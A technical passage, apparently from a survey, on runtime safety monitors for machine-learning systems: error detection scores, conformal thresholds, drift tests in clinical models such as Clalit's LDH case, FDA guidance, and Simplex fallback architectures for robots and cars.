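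Engineers can write such rules themselves or learn them from data. Ferreira and colleagues mention a monitor that learns which box sizes are normal in each part of the picture. Another monitor is for objects that move in a regular cycle on a production line. It learns where an object should be at a given time and discards detections elsewhere.

The checks need no labelled failures, and they can reveal missed objects, for which an object detector gives no box and no confidence. But they depend on the model being right some of the time. If the network misses a pedestrian in every frame and in both cameras, its predictions are consistent and the checks find no error. The checks can also raise a false alarm when a pedestrian walks behind a bus. A rule that waits for the object to reappear raises the alarm too late to help in the frame where it was missing.

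For single images, a monitor can create its own sequence by changing the image slightly and checking whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and some noise. Across 16 pairings of a convolutional network with a dataset, a score based on the label's stability and confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.819. Plain softmax did better, at 0.876, and needed one run of the network instead of seven.

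This is because a change to the image can flip the label only if it closes the margin between the two highest logits. That margin is 5 for logits of 7 and 2, but only 0.5 for logits of 7 and 6.5. Softmax confidence already reflects this difference. With only two classes, it is 0.993 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Changing the image would therefore add information only if the logits moved more for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement separated wrong from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

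Stability does help when something has distorted the network's confidence. Adversarial changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range often made networks confidently wrong. Softmax confidence then separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, while the stability score reached 0.83. An attacker who knows about the monitor can make the wrong label stable too, but far fewer of the attacks then succeed.

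### How plain softmax compares under shift

Softmax detects errors surprisingly well, given how overconfident networks are. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found no advanced method that consistently beat it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), the largest recent comparison, extends this result to shifted images. It compared softmax with 19 other detectors on five ImageNet networks. Each network classified 77 shifted sets of images, giving 385 combinations of network and test set. Of the 77 sets, 75 had artificial damage such as blur or noise, one contained natural photographs that often mislead classifiers, and one contained drawings and other renditions.

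The table covers the detectors that came first in at least one combination. The counts use excess AURC.

| Detector | What it uses | Matched or beat softmax | Largest loss of AUROC against softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | softmax and distance within the predicted class | 382 of 385 | 0.0002 |
| SIRC (residual) | softmax and length of the residual features | 289 | 0.039 |
| TrustScore | nearest neighbours from each class | 130 | 0.133 |
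| DOCTOR | all softmax values | 64 | 0.032 |
| fDBD | distance to the boundaries between classes | 53 | 0.066 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | distance to class averages | 34 | 0.438 |
| GEN | a form of entropy | 12 | 0.115 |
| ASH | reshaped activations | 1 | 0.334 |

Softmax was the best of all 20 detectors in only three combinations. But the detectors that don't build on it were usually less accurate, sometimes much less. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.85 for softmax. Many errors are confusions between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and the features of these images can be quite ordinary.

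CANARY, which Shin and Kim propose, adds a distance to softmax instead of replacing it:

1. It removes from the image's features the 512 directions that vary most among correctly classified training images. These mainly distinguish the classes, which softmax already reflects.
2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. It compares the distance and the softmax confidence with those of correctly classified validation images. This gives two values between 0 and 1, *s*ᵣ for the distance and *s*ₘ for softmax, and low values are suspicious.
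4. It combines them with a weight *w*, which the developers choose on undamaged validation images:

trust = *w* · ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) · ln *s*ᵣ

The best weight for the softmax score was between 0.70 and 0.95, so that score dominates. With *w* = 0.8, an image with *s*ₘ = 0.5 and *s*ᵣ = 0.01 gets the same trust as one with 0.23 on both. Averaged over the 77 test sets, the AUROC rose by only 0.001 on ViT-B/16 and 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4, the network on which softmax was weakest. CANARY also can't detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class.

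The choice of distance matters even when the monitor also uses softmax. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a feature distance to softmax and entropy made error detection worse. A monitor can also keep two scores separate and give each its own threshold, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) does to catch both errors and foreign images. The paper's measure uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so it gives an optimistic limit on what a developer could achieve with thresholds fixed in advance.

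Most of this evidence concerns classifiers. The liver monitor shows that softmax can be a poor choice when the output is a shape and other networks are available for comparison.

### A threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from a limit on false alarms. It works with any model and any score, and it doesn't assume a bell curve or any other form for the scores. The engineers proceed as follows:

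1. They choose the highest false-alarm rate *α* they will accept.
2. They collect *n* cases that the model got right and that played no part in training the model or the monitor. These are the calibration cases.
3. They compute the monitor's score for each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. They calculate *m* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the *m*-th smallest score as the threshold.

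With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, *m* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every order of the scores is equally likely. Independent cases from the same distribution meet this condition. Now add the score of a new correct case to the 99 calibration scores. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if at least 95 calibration scores are below it, so its rank must be 96, 97, 98, 99 or 100. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 5/100. In general,

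P(false alarm) ≤ (*n* + 1 − *m*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Ties can only make false alarms rarer. Kalita and Singh use the same proof to set an upper bound on how often a mild change flips a label that their monitor has certified as stable, and the bound held in all 84 of their runs.

The formula also gives the smallest usable sample. For a limit of 5%, the engineers need at least 19 cases, because with 18, *m* would be 19 and there is no 19th score. With exactly 19 cases, the threshold is the highest score. A limit of one in a thousand requires at least 999 cases.

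The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the rate for any one set can be higher or lower. With 99 cases and a continuous score, the actual false-alarm rate lies between about 2% and 9% for nine in ten such sets. With 999 cases, it lies between about 4% and 6%.

The calibration set should exclude inputs the model gets wrong, because their high scores would raise the threshold. Guérin and colleagues improved activation boxes by leaving out misclassified images, and they expected the same step to help with choosing thresholds.

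### What the guarantee leaves out

A limit on false alarms does not limit missed errors. For example, if a monitor ignores the image and draws a random number as its score, a conformal threshold with a 5% limit will still keep false alarms to 5% of correct predictions, but the monitor will miss 95% of the errors.

To limit missed errors, engineers have to calibrate the threshold on the model's known errors. If they have scores from 99 wrong predictions and set the monitor to raise an alarm for any score at or above the 5th smallest, it misses a new error with a probability of 5%, provided that new errors resemble the old ones. But if the model has an error rate of 1%, engineers need about 9,900 labelled predictions to get 99 errors. A threshold low enough to catch most errors may also cause far too many false alarms. Bennett and colleagues add that developers may have to find new failures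 each time they update the model.

Selective risk can have a guarantee too. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses an algorithm that picks a threshold for a target error rate among accepted predictions, given a user-specified limit on the chance of exceeding that target. The guarantee also requires many labelled cases. For a threshold fixed beforehand, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% requires 299 accepted predictions with no errors.

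The false-alarm guarantee can fail when conditions change, because new scores are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the scores of correct predictions follow a bell curve, and rain raises all of them by one standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false alarms would then give 26%. Bennett and colleagues chose the liver monitor's threshold by a different rule, on 400 other patients, nearly all from the same hospital network. Its false-alarm rate also rose, from 12% of good outlines on new scans from the hospital to 23% on scans from elsewhere. For softmax, the rate rose from 20% to 48%.

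Exchangeability can fail even under ordinary conditions. If all 99 calibration images come from one flight, they share its light, runway and camera settings, so they resemble each other more than they resemble images from the next flight. Taking one random image from each of 99 flights avoids this.

### False alarms over a whole episode

The limit so far applies to a single decision. An agent or a vehicle makes many, and its operator cares about how often a normal run is interrupted. If each decision has a false-alarm probability of 5% and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 decisions is

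1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

So 99.4% of faultless episodes would set off at least one false alarm, with an average of five per episode. The agent would almost never finish a task if the first alarm stopped it.

Engineers could lower the limit for each decision to 0.05%, which is 5% divided by 100. This keeps the probability of any false alarm in the episode at or below 5%, whether or not the decisions are independent. But a limit this low requires at least 1,999 calibration cases, and it is stricter than necessary when successive scores are alike. If a score stays the same throughout an episode, for example, 100 decisions carry no more risk of a false alarm than one.

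A better remedy is to calibrate on whole episodes. The engineers record 99 successful episodes, keep only the highest score from each, and use the 95th smallest of these scores as the threshold. A new successful episode sets off an alarm only when its highest score exceeds the threshold, which has a probability of at most 5% by the same ranking argument. The scores within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because only the episodes need to be exchangeable. Kalita and Singh similarly calibrate on the largest effect of six changes to an image. Researchers also calibrate monitors for robot arms on whole episodes.

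The higher threshold makes errors harder to catch. Suppose normal scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and an error raises the score by three standard deviations for a single step. A threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of normal decisions lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and catches the error 91% of the time. A threshold that gives false alarms in only 5% of 100-step episodes lies 3.28 standard deviations above the mean and catches the error only 39% of the time. The monitor has more chances to catch an error that lasts several steps.

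The new episodes must also be as long as the calibration episodes. In this example, the same threshold gives a false alarm in 40% of episodes with 1,000 steps, because a longer episode has more chances to reach a high score. A system that runs for months has no natural episodes, so its operators need sequential tests, which control false alarms over a continuing stream of data.

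## Detecting slow change in a deployed model

A population can change while each case still looks normal. Suppose a hospital's risk model is wrong on 20% of patients over 80 and on 5% of everyone else. If the share of patients over 80 grows from 10% to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 11%. Each new patient resembles many in the training data, so a monitor that judges patients one at a time will not detect the change. Detecting it requires comparing many recent patients with many earlier ones.

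Such a gradual or lasting change is called drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes it as a "soft failure", in which performance declines slowly. A single unreadable scan or extreme laboratory value can cause a sudden "hard failure". Medicine is a good field for studying drift because clinical models stay in use for years and patient records often show whether a prediction came true.

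### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* stand for what the model knows about a patient and *y* for the outcome it predicts.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how often each *x* occurs | the risk of *y* for a given *x* | a model trained on elderly patients now serves younger ones | yes |
| Label shift | how often each *y* occurs | the features of patients with a given *y* | an outbreak makes a disease more common | usually, because more patients have its symptoms |
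| Concept drift | the risk of *y* for a given *x* | how often each *x* occurs | new guidelines change the diagnosis for the same findings | no |

Pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so no test of the inputs can detect it. Whether a real change counts as concept drift can depend on which features a hospital records. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (2026) simulates clinics in which a respiratory wave brings in more high-risk patients. If the recorded features identified these patients, the wave would be a covariate shift, and the model would hardly need to change. In the simulation the features don't identify them, so the same feature values now indicate a higher risk.

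Label shift also makes predicted probabilities wrong. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, used in a hospital where 20% do. The odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whose features meant a 50% risk in the first hospital has a 69% risk in the second, but the model still predicts 50%. It still ranks patients correctly, so its AUROC stays the same. Guan and colleagues also describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, in which the rankings stayed accurate while the predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates.

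### Comparing old and new patients

A two-sample test compares a sample from before deployment with a recent one. It calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. At the 5% level, the monitor raises an alarm when that probability is below 5%.

For a single feature, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value *v*, it compares the share of old patients at or below *v* with the share of new patients at or below *v*, and takes the largest gap:

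*D* = max |*F*ₒₗₔ(*v*) − *F*ₙₑ𝓌(*v*)|

If 60% of old patients but only 45% of new ones have a lactate level of 1.5 or less, *D* is at least 0.15. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the 5% limit is about 0.06, so the monitor would raise an alarm. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) applied this test to a hospital model during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lactate and albumin, a blood protein, differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but no longer did in 2023. Retraining the model on the 2021 patients might have fitted it to temporary conditions.

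Separate tests miss changes in how features go together. Age and blood pressure could each keep the same distribution while the link between them reversed. Joint tests can detect this. The Friedman–Rafsky test connects all patients, old and new, in a network of the shortest total length and counts the links between an old patient and a new one. If the samples are equally large and nothing has changed, about half the links are of this mixed kind, and far fewer suggest a shift. Maximum mean discrepancy uses a similarity *k* between patients:

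MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 · average *k*(old, new)

If patients have an average similarity of 0.5 within each group but only 0.3 across groups, the result is 0.4. Without a shift, it would be close to zero. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that such tests need more data as the number of features grows, and that their results depend on the choice of similarity measure.

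Very large samples make the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test too sensitive. With 100,000 patients in each group, its alarm limit falls to 0.006. If the feature follows a bell curve, a shift of about 0.015 standard deviations triggers an alarm, whether or not it affects any prediction.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels often arrive late. For example, nobody can fully check a prediction about the coming year until the year is over. Developers therefore try to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs alone. If the model's confidence values are well calibrated, their average equals its accuracy. But drift can destroy the calibration, and some models are badly calibrated from the start. The overconfident image classifier in *ShiftGuard* would have looked almost six points more accurate by this measure than it was.

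Black Box Shift Estimation, which Dolin and colleagues recommend for measuring label shift, uses the model's known error rates instead. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. When 10% of patients are sick, it flags 17% of all patients. Now the share of flagged patients rises to 24%. If *π* is the new share of sick patients, then

0.24 = 0.80*π* + 0.10(1 − *π*)

which gives *π* = 0.20. The disease has apparently become twice as common. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the model still flags sick and healthy patients at the old rates. A faulty instrument that made the model flag 17.8% of healthy patients would also raise the total to 24%.

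| Situation | Patients who are sick | Flagged patients who are sick | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 47% | 89% |
| The disease has become more common | 20% | 67% | 88% |
| The model flags more healthy patients | 10% | 33% | 82% |

The share of flagged patients is the same in the last two rows, so it can't show which explanation is right. Doctors could find out by examining 30 randomly chosen flagged patients, of whom about 20 would be sick in one case and about 10 in the other. Developers can also use substitute labels that arrive sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90 days. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes can be noisy and can also drift.

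### Why daily testing misleads

False alarms add up over repeated tests, just as they do over the many decisions of an episode. A team that tests a stable model every day at the 5% level, on fresh data each time, should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Rerunning the test on all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem. With equal amounts of new data between tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred, and it keeps rising towards certainty. False alarms also add up across features, and a monitor that tests 48 features separately at the 5% level raises 2.4 per round on average.

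Sequential tests allow a team to look as often as it likes. Suppose the team accepts an error rate of 10% and wants to know if it has risen. It starts with an evidence value *E* = 1 and updates it after each labelled case:

- If the prediction was wrong, it multiplies *E* by 2.
- If the prediction was right, it multiplies *E* by 8/9.

At an error rate of exactly 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so *E* has no tendency to grow on average. At lower error rates, it tends to shrink. A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives

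P(*E* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

With a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole lifetime is at most 5%, provided that each case's probability of error, given everything that happened before it, is at most 10%. On average, the test needs about 70 labelled cases to detect a rise in the error rate to 20%, and about 800 to detect a rise to 15%.

A long good period makes this test slow to react. After 100 cases with an error rate of 5%, *E* is typically near 0.0004, which adds about 170 cases to the delay when the rate later jumps to 20%. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by resetting *E* to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The resets mean that the chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers control the average time between false alarms instead. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms, and the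 chart still detects a jump to 20% after about 200 cases.

### A new blood test at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when one of the model's inputs drifted. The model combines many small decision trees. It uses 48 features, including laboratory values, diagnoses, medicines and procedures, to estimate the probability that a patient will need a hospital stay within a year. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019 and tested it on data from the following year. It then built the model into a platform that helps thousands of doctors and community nurses plan follow-up.

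Clalit also monitored the model's inputs. In mid-2023, the monitor detected a shift in patients' most recent values for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. An investigation traced the shift to a new LDH test kit, which Clalit had adopted centrally in March 2023. The distribution had been stable since 2018 and shifted gradually over the next 18 months, probably because a patient's most recent value changes only when the patient is tested again.

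Only the measurement had changed, not the patients' health. Dolin and colleagues classify changes in data collection as covariate shift, but a new kit can also change the risk that a given LDH value indicates, which is concept drift. Clalit could detect the change without labels because the LDH values had shifted.

The researchers then simulated the effect on predictions by running the model on past data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By 18 months, the drift would have changed the absolute risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. A 0.1-point change, such as from 12% to 12.1%, would affect care only for patients very close to a cut-off in the nurses' list. The simulation did not measure how many patients would have crossed one.

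The alarm was correct, but the shift was nearly harmless. The case is therefore only weak evidence that monitoring protects performance, which is how Noori and colleagues present it. It is better evidence that input monitoring can find a cause early. The monitor detected the shift within months, while the outcomes of predictions made in March 2023 were complete only a year later. The discovery also helps with any other model that uses LDH, and the same kind of change in a more important feature could have done real damage.

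Staff still have to investigate harmless alarms, and if most alarms lead to nothing, they may stop taking them seriously. A team can reduce both problems by measuring how much a shift changes the model's scores before deciding how urgently to act. Clalit's simulation measured this change without outcome data.

### The argument for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In their scheme, a team first tests whether the data have changed and then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount *τ*:

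alarm if there is significant evidence that *M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

Here *M*₀ is the model's performance before deployment and *M*₁ is its current performance. This second test would not raise an alarm for a shift as harmless as the one at Clalit, however large the sample. For monitors that run many tests at once, they point to procedures that limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

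They prefer this scheme to three alternatives. A model that keeps learning after deployment needs a steady supply of labels, can adapt to noise, and leaves no fixed version for regulators to examine. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred, but not which features or patients it affected, and it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Monitors based on conformal prediction assume that data are exchangeable, and hospital data often are not. The last objection also applies to their own tests, which assume that cases within each period are independent. In a New York hospital system that Noori and colleagues studied, 2.9 million predictions were for 791,319 patients, so many cases came from the same people.

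The performance test also requires labels, which are scarce. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the most informative cases, and cite methods that do this without invalidating the test. Some failures are hard to find without labels. In an intensive care unit in Bern, a model predicted circulatory failure partly from blood lactate. As the age of the last lactate measurement rose from under 2 hours to over 22, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even for patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The developers had looked for this effect beforehand but found only a minor one, because their test left out cases with missing measurements.

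Averages can hide failures in small groups. The New York model, which predicted which patients would miss their appointments, estimated that 31.7% of evening appointments would be missed, but 58.5% were. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions, so this error hardly affected the average. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) likewise found that using an outdated model reduced accuracy much more in certain subgroups than in the whole population. Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have become differently distributed across patients, which can reveal a decline among some patients even if overall accuracy is stable.

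Small groups also produce false alarms. In Bern, a CUSUM chart tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. Its value briefly rose to 0.231, above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell again. Noori and colleagues attribute the spike to the small number of patients in each period. The limit was also uncertain, because they had estimated normal variation from only two periods.

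Treatment can also make a good model look wrong. If nurses prevent a third of the hospital stays among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, only 20% of these patients go to hospital, and the monitor counts the difference as an error. Dolin and colleagues leave such causal questions to future work.

### What the FDA requires and proposes

American manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their devices, and they must manage risks under the FDA's quality rules. There is no general requirement to submit a plan for detecting drift. The agency's main proposal is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance that recommends such plans. They could cover changes in patients, input data, data quality and users' behaviour, as well as how the manufacturer will respond. Whether the FDA would require one depends on the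 route to market:

- For a device similar to one already on sale (a 510(k) submission), it generally would not, unless the rules for that type of device already include one.
- For a new type of device (a De Novo request), it may make a plan mandatory for that type from then on.
- For a device that needs full premarket approval, it may make a plan a condition of approval.

The draft also says that factors such as data drift "may not always raise concerns about patient harm", which fits the Clalit case. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

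Some clinical software falls outside these plans. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that, under January 2026 guidance, software is probably not a regulated device if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to judge it.

The FDA is still gathering evidence on how to monitor the rest. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it asked manufacturers and hospitals how they detect drift and what triggers a closer investigation. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and accepted comments until 19 October. Neither document sets policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*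 (2026), the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Patients would then depend more on monitoring to catch errors early, which is hardest where outcomes take months or years to appear.

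## What happens after an alarm, and whether the system becomes safer

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. A monitor that recognises every pedestrian a car's detector misses still won't prevent collisions if its alarms come too late for the car to stop. Engineers therefore have to design the response together with the monitor and measure how they affect the safety of the whole system.

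### Responses and their deadlines

| Response | When it works | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame and rely on earlier ones | the fault is brief | fog or a dirty lens spoils every frame |
| Use another sensor | the sensor does not share the fault | a laser scanner measures shapes but can't read a sign |
| Slow down | there is room and time | an aircraft has to keep a minimum speed |
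| Hand over to a person | the person is alert and understands the situation | attention fades when alarms are rare |
| Switch to a simpler controller | that controller can still keep the system safe | it does the task worse, or only stops |

The longer a monitor takes to raise an alarm, the less time is left to respond. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), monitors that reason about the causes of a robot's failure run only about one check a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop, so waiting a second for the alarm doubles the stopping distance. A delay of 0.1 seconds would add only 1.4 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify a response, a deadline and a responsible person or component for every condition they monitor. They should also decide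 what happens when the monitor fails.

A fallback can create a new hazard. If a delivery drone lands because its obstacle detector has failed, it may come down on a road or a tree. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, criticise earlier work for assuming that a fallback such as a handover to a person is always safe. Their controller looks for a "recovery set", a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without its neural network. A drone standing still in a field is in such a state, since it can keep its motors off. At every step, the controller plans both the normal flight and an escape into the recovery set that uses only sensors that are still reliable. It changes the normal flight only as much as needed to keep an escape available.

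The fallback must also keep working despite the fault that caused the alarm. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensor or timing failure can invalidate both the check on an action and the fallback. It also distinguishes safety from finishing the task. For example, a robot that stops while carrying a mug still needs a suitable surface to put it on.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to organise the switch to a simpler controller. Lui Sha pioneered it for control systems, and engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural networks. It has three parts:

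- The complex controller, here a neural network, normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The simple controller may do no more than stop the system, but engineers can analyse it mathematically.
- The monitor checks the state of the system and decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

The switching rule depends on what the simple controller can still rescue. Its region of attraction is the set of states from which it will bring the system back to equilibrium. To find part of this region, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, a measure *V* of the distance from equilibrium that always decreases under the simple controller. For a balanced pendulum, it can take the form

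*V*(**x**) = **x**ᵀ**P x**

where **x** lists the deviations in angle and speed, and the matrix **P** weights them. If *V* decreases everywhere in the ellipsoid *V*(**x**) ≤ *c*, the simple controller never leaves that ellipsoid. The monitor uses *V* as its score and a value slightly below *c* as its threshold, because the state keeps moving while the controllers change over.

Emergency braking is a simpler example. A car at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* can stop before an obstacle if the distance is at least *v*² / (2*a*), or 14 metres at the speed and braking rate used above. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to start braking by the time the distance falls to 15.4 metres. The rule holds however well or badly the network drives beyond that distance.

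Nesti and colleagues built the architecture for a pendulum and for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Both controllers run on one chip but in separate virtual machines. The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the simple controller run in a protected machine with predictable timing. The monitor can therefore also switch to the simple controller if the network's output arrives late or an attacker gets into the Linux side. For the rover, the team replaced the region of attraction with limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that cover every hazard for such a system. The monitor returns control to the network once the state is safe again. Designers can set a stricter limit for returning to the network than for leaving it, which stops the controllers from alternating rapidly and destabilising the system.

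When the proven region is much smaller than the true one, the monitor interrupts the network unnecessarily, in states that the simple controller could still have handled. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem with several backup controllers, which let the network operate in more states than a single one would.

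### Letting the checker use the learned model's outputs

A pendulum has sensors for its angle, so its monitor knows the state. A car's monitor doesn't know whether there is an obstacle ahead, since finding obstacles is the network's job. Perception Simplex, an extension of the architecture, adds a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that groups the scanner's points into objects. Its designers proved that it finds any obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies

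*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. More distant obstacles have to be taller, which limits the speed at which the car can always stop in time. When the network misses an obstacle that the scanner finds, the car brakes to a full stop. But the checker doesn't know where the lanes are, so the car also stops for harmless objects beside its path.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information pass both ways between the checker and the learned components. The checker sends the obstacle's position to the learned planner and requests a new plan, and it overrides the planner only if the new plan is also unsafe. The checker also receives the lane boundaries the network detects. It uses these to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignore the rest.

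Safety standards normally forbid a checker from using such unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the output is independent of the function being checked, meaning that no information flows between them in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition because the obstacle detector doesn't use its results. An output that feeds the obstacle detector doesn't meet it, because a single fault could cause errors in both the detector and its checker.

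The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection fails as well, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a system failure, *f*₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the checker.

| Design | Probability of failure if both functions are faulty | With *f*₁ = *f*₂ = *f*₃ = 0.5 |
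|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) | 0.625 |
| No checker | *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) | 0.75 |

How often this happens is a separate question, because "independent" here refers to the flow of information, not the chance that both functions fail together. Both use the same sensor data, so fog could make both fail at once.

The researchers tested the designs in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each case. To simulate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With a parked obstacle in its lane, the car crashed every time under the network alone and always stopped under both Simplex designs. With an obstacle near the lane, there were no crashes. The car finished the route in one run of ten with Perception Simplex, because it kept braking to a halt, and in seven runs with Synergistic Simplex.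 In a different simulator, whose planner can accept new constraints, replanning let the car get past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. All the tests used stationary obstacles, and the researchers assumed working sensors and correct lane detection.

### Correcting a perception instead of rejecting it

A system can also keep driving on a doubtful perception if it allows for the likely error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, do this for a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane:

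1. Before deployment, they collect about 5,000 pairs of the network's estimates and the true states in various weather conditions.
2. They train a Bayesian neural network on these pairs. Given an estimate, it produces a set of true states that could have led to it.
3. While driving, the system picks the riskiest state in this set, such as the one with the shortest distance to the vehicle ahead.
4. The ordinary controller acts as if that state were true.

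If the camera network estimates a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 34, the car drives as if it were 22. An action that is safe for the riskiest possible state is also safe for the true state, provided that the range of possible states includes the true one and the measure of risk ranks the states correctly.

The researchers combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 simulated scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the camera networks, only the nine in clear weather ended safely, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. The journeys took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car didn't become safer just by driving slowly.

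In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The method therefore shifts the risk of error from the camera network to a second learned model, but it avoids having to either trust a frame completely or discard it.

### Three measures of a monitor's effect

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that apply to any system with a monitor. They start from two scores for everything that follows a prediction: *S* for safety, which drops if there is a collision, for example, and *M* for progress on the task. For *n* labelled inputs,

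safety gain = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*(with monitor) − *S*(model alone)]

residual hazard = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*(perfect model) − *S*(with monitor)]

availability cost = (1/*n*) Σ [*M*(model alone) − *M*(with monitor)]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. If every accepted error does the same harm and every rejected correct prediction costs the same, the formulas reduce to counting:

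safety gain = errors caught / *n*

residual hazard = errors missed / *n*

availability cost = correct predictions rejected / *n*

If the model's error rate is *e*, these equal *e* · TPR, *e* · (1 − TPR) and (1 − *e*) · FPR. Unlike TPR and FPR, they depend on how often the model is wrong. But the counting version gives every mistake the same weight, so misreading a "stop" sign as a speed limit of 30 counts the same as confusing limits of 20 and 30. Engineers who know the hazards can give the two mistakes different values of *S*.

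### The runway experiment

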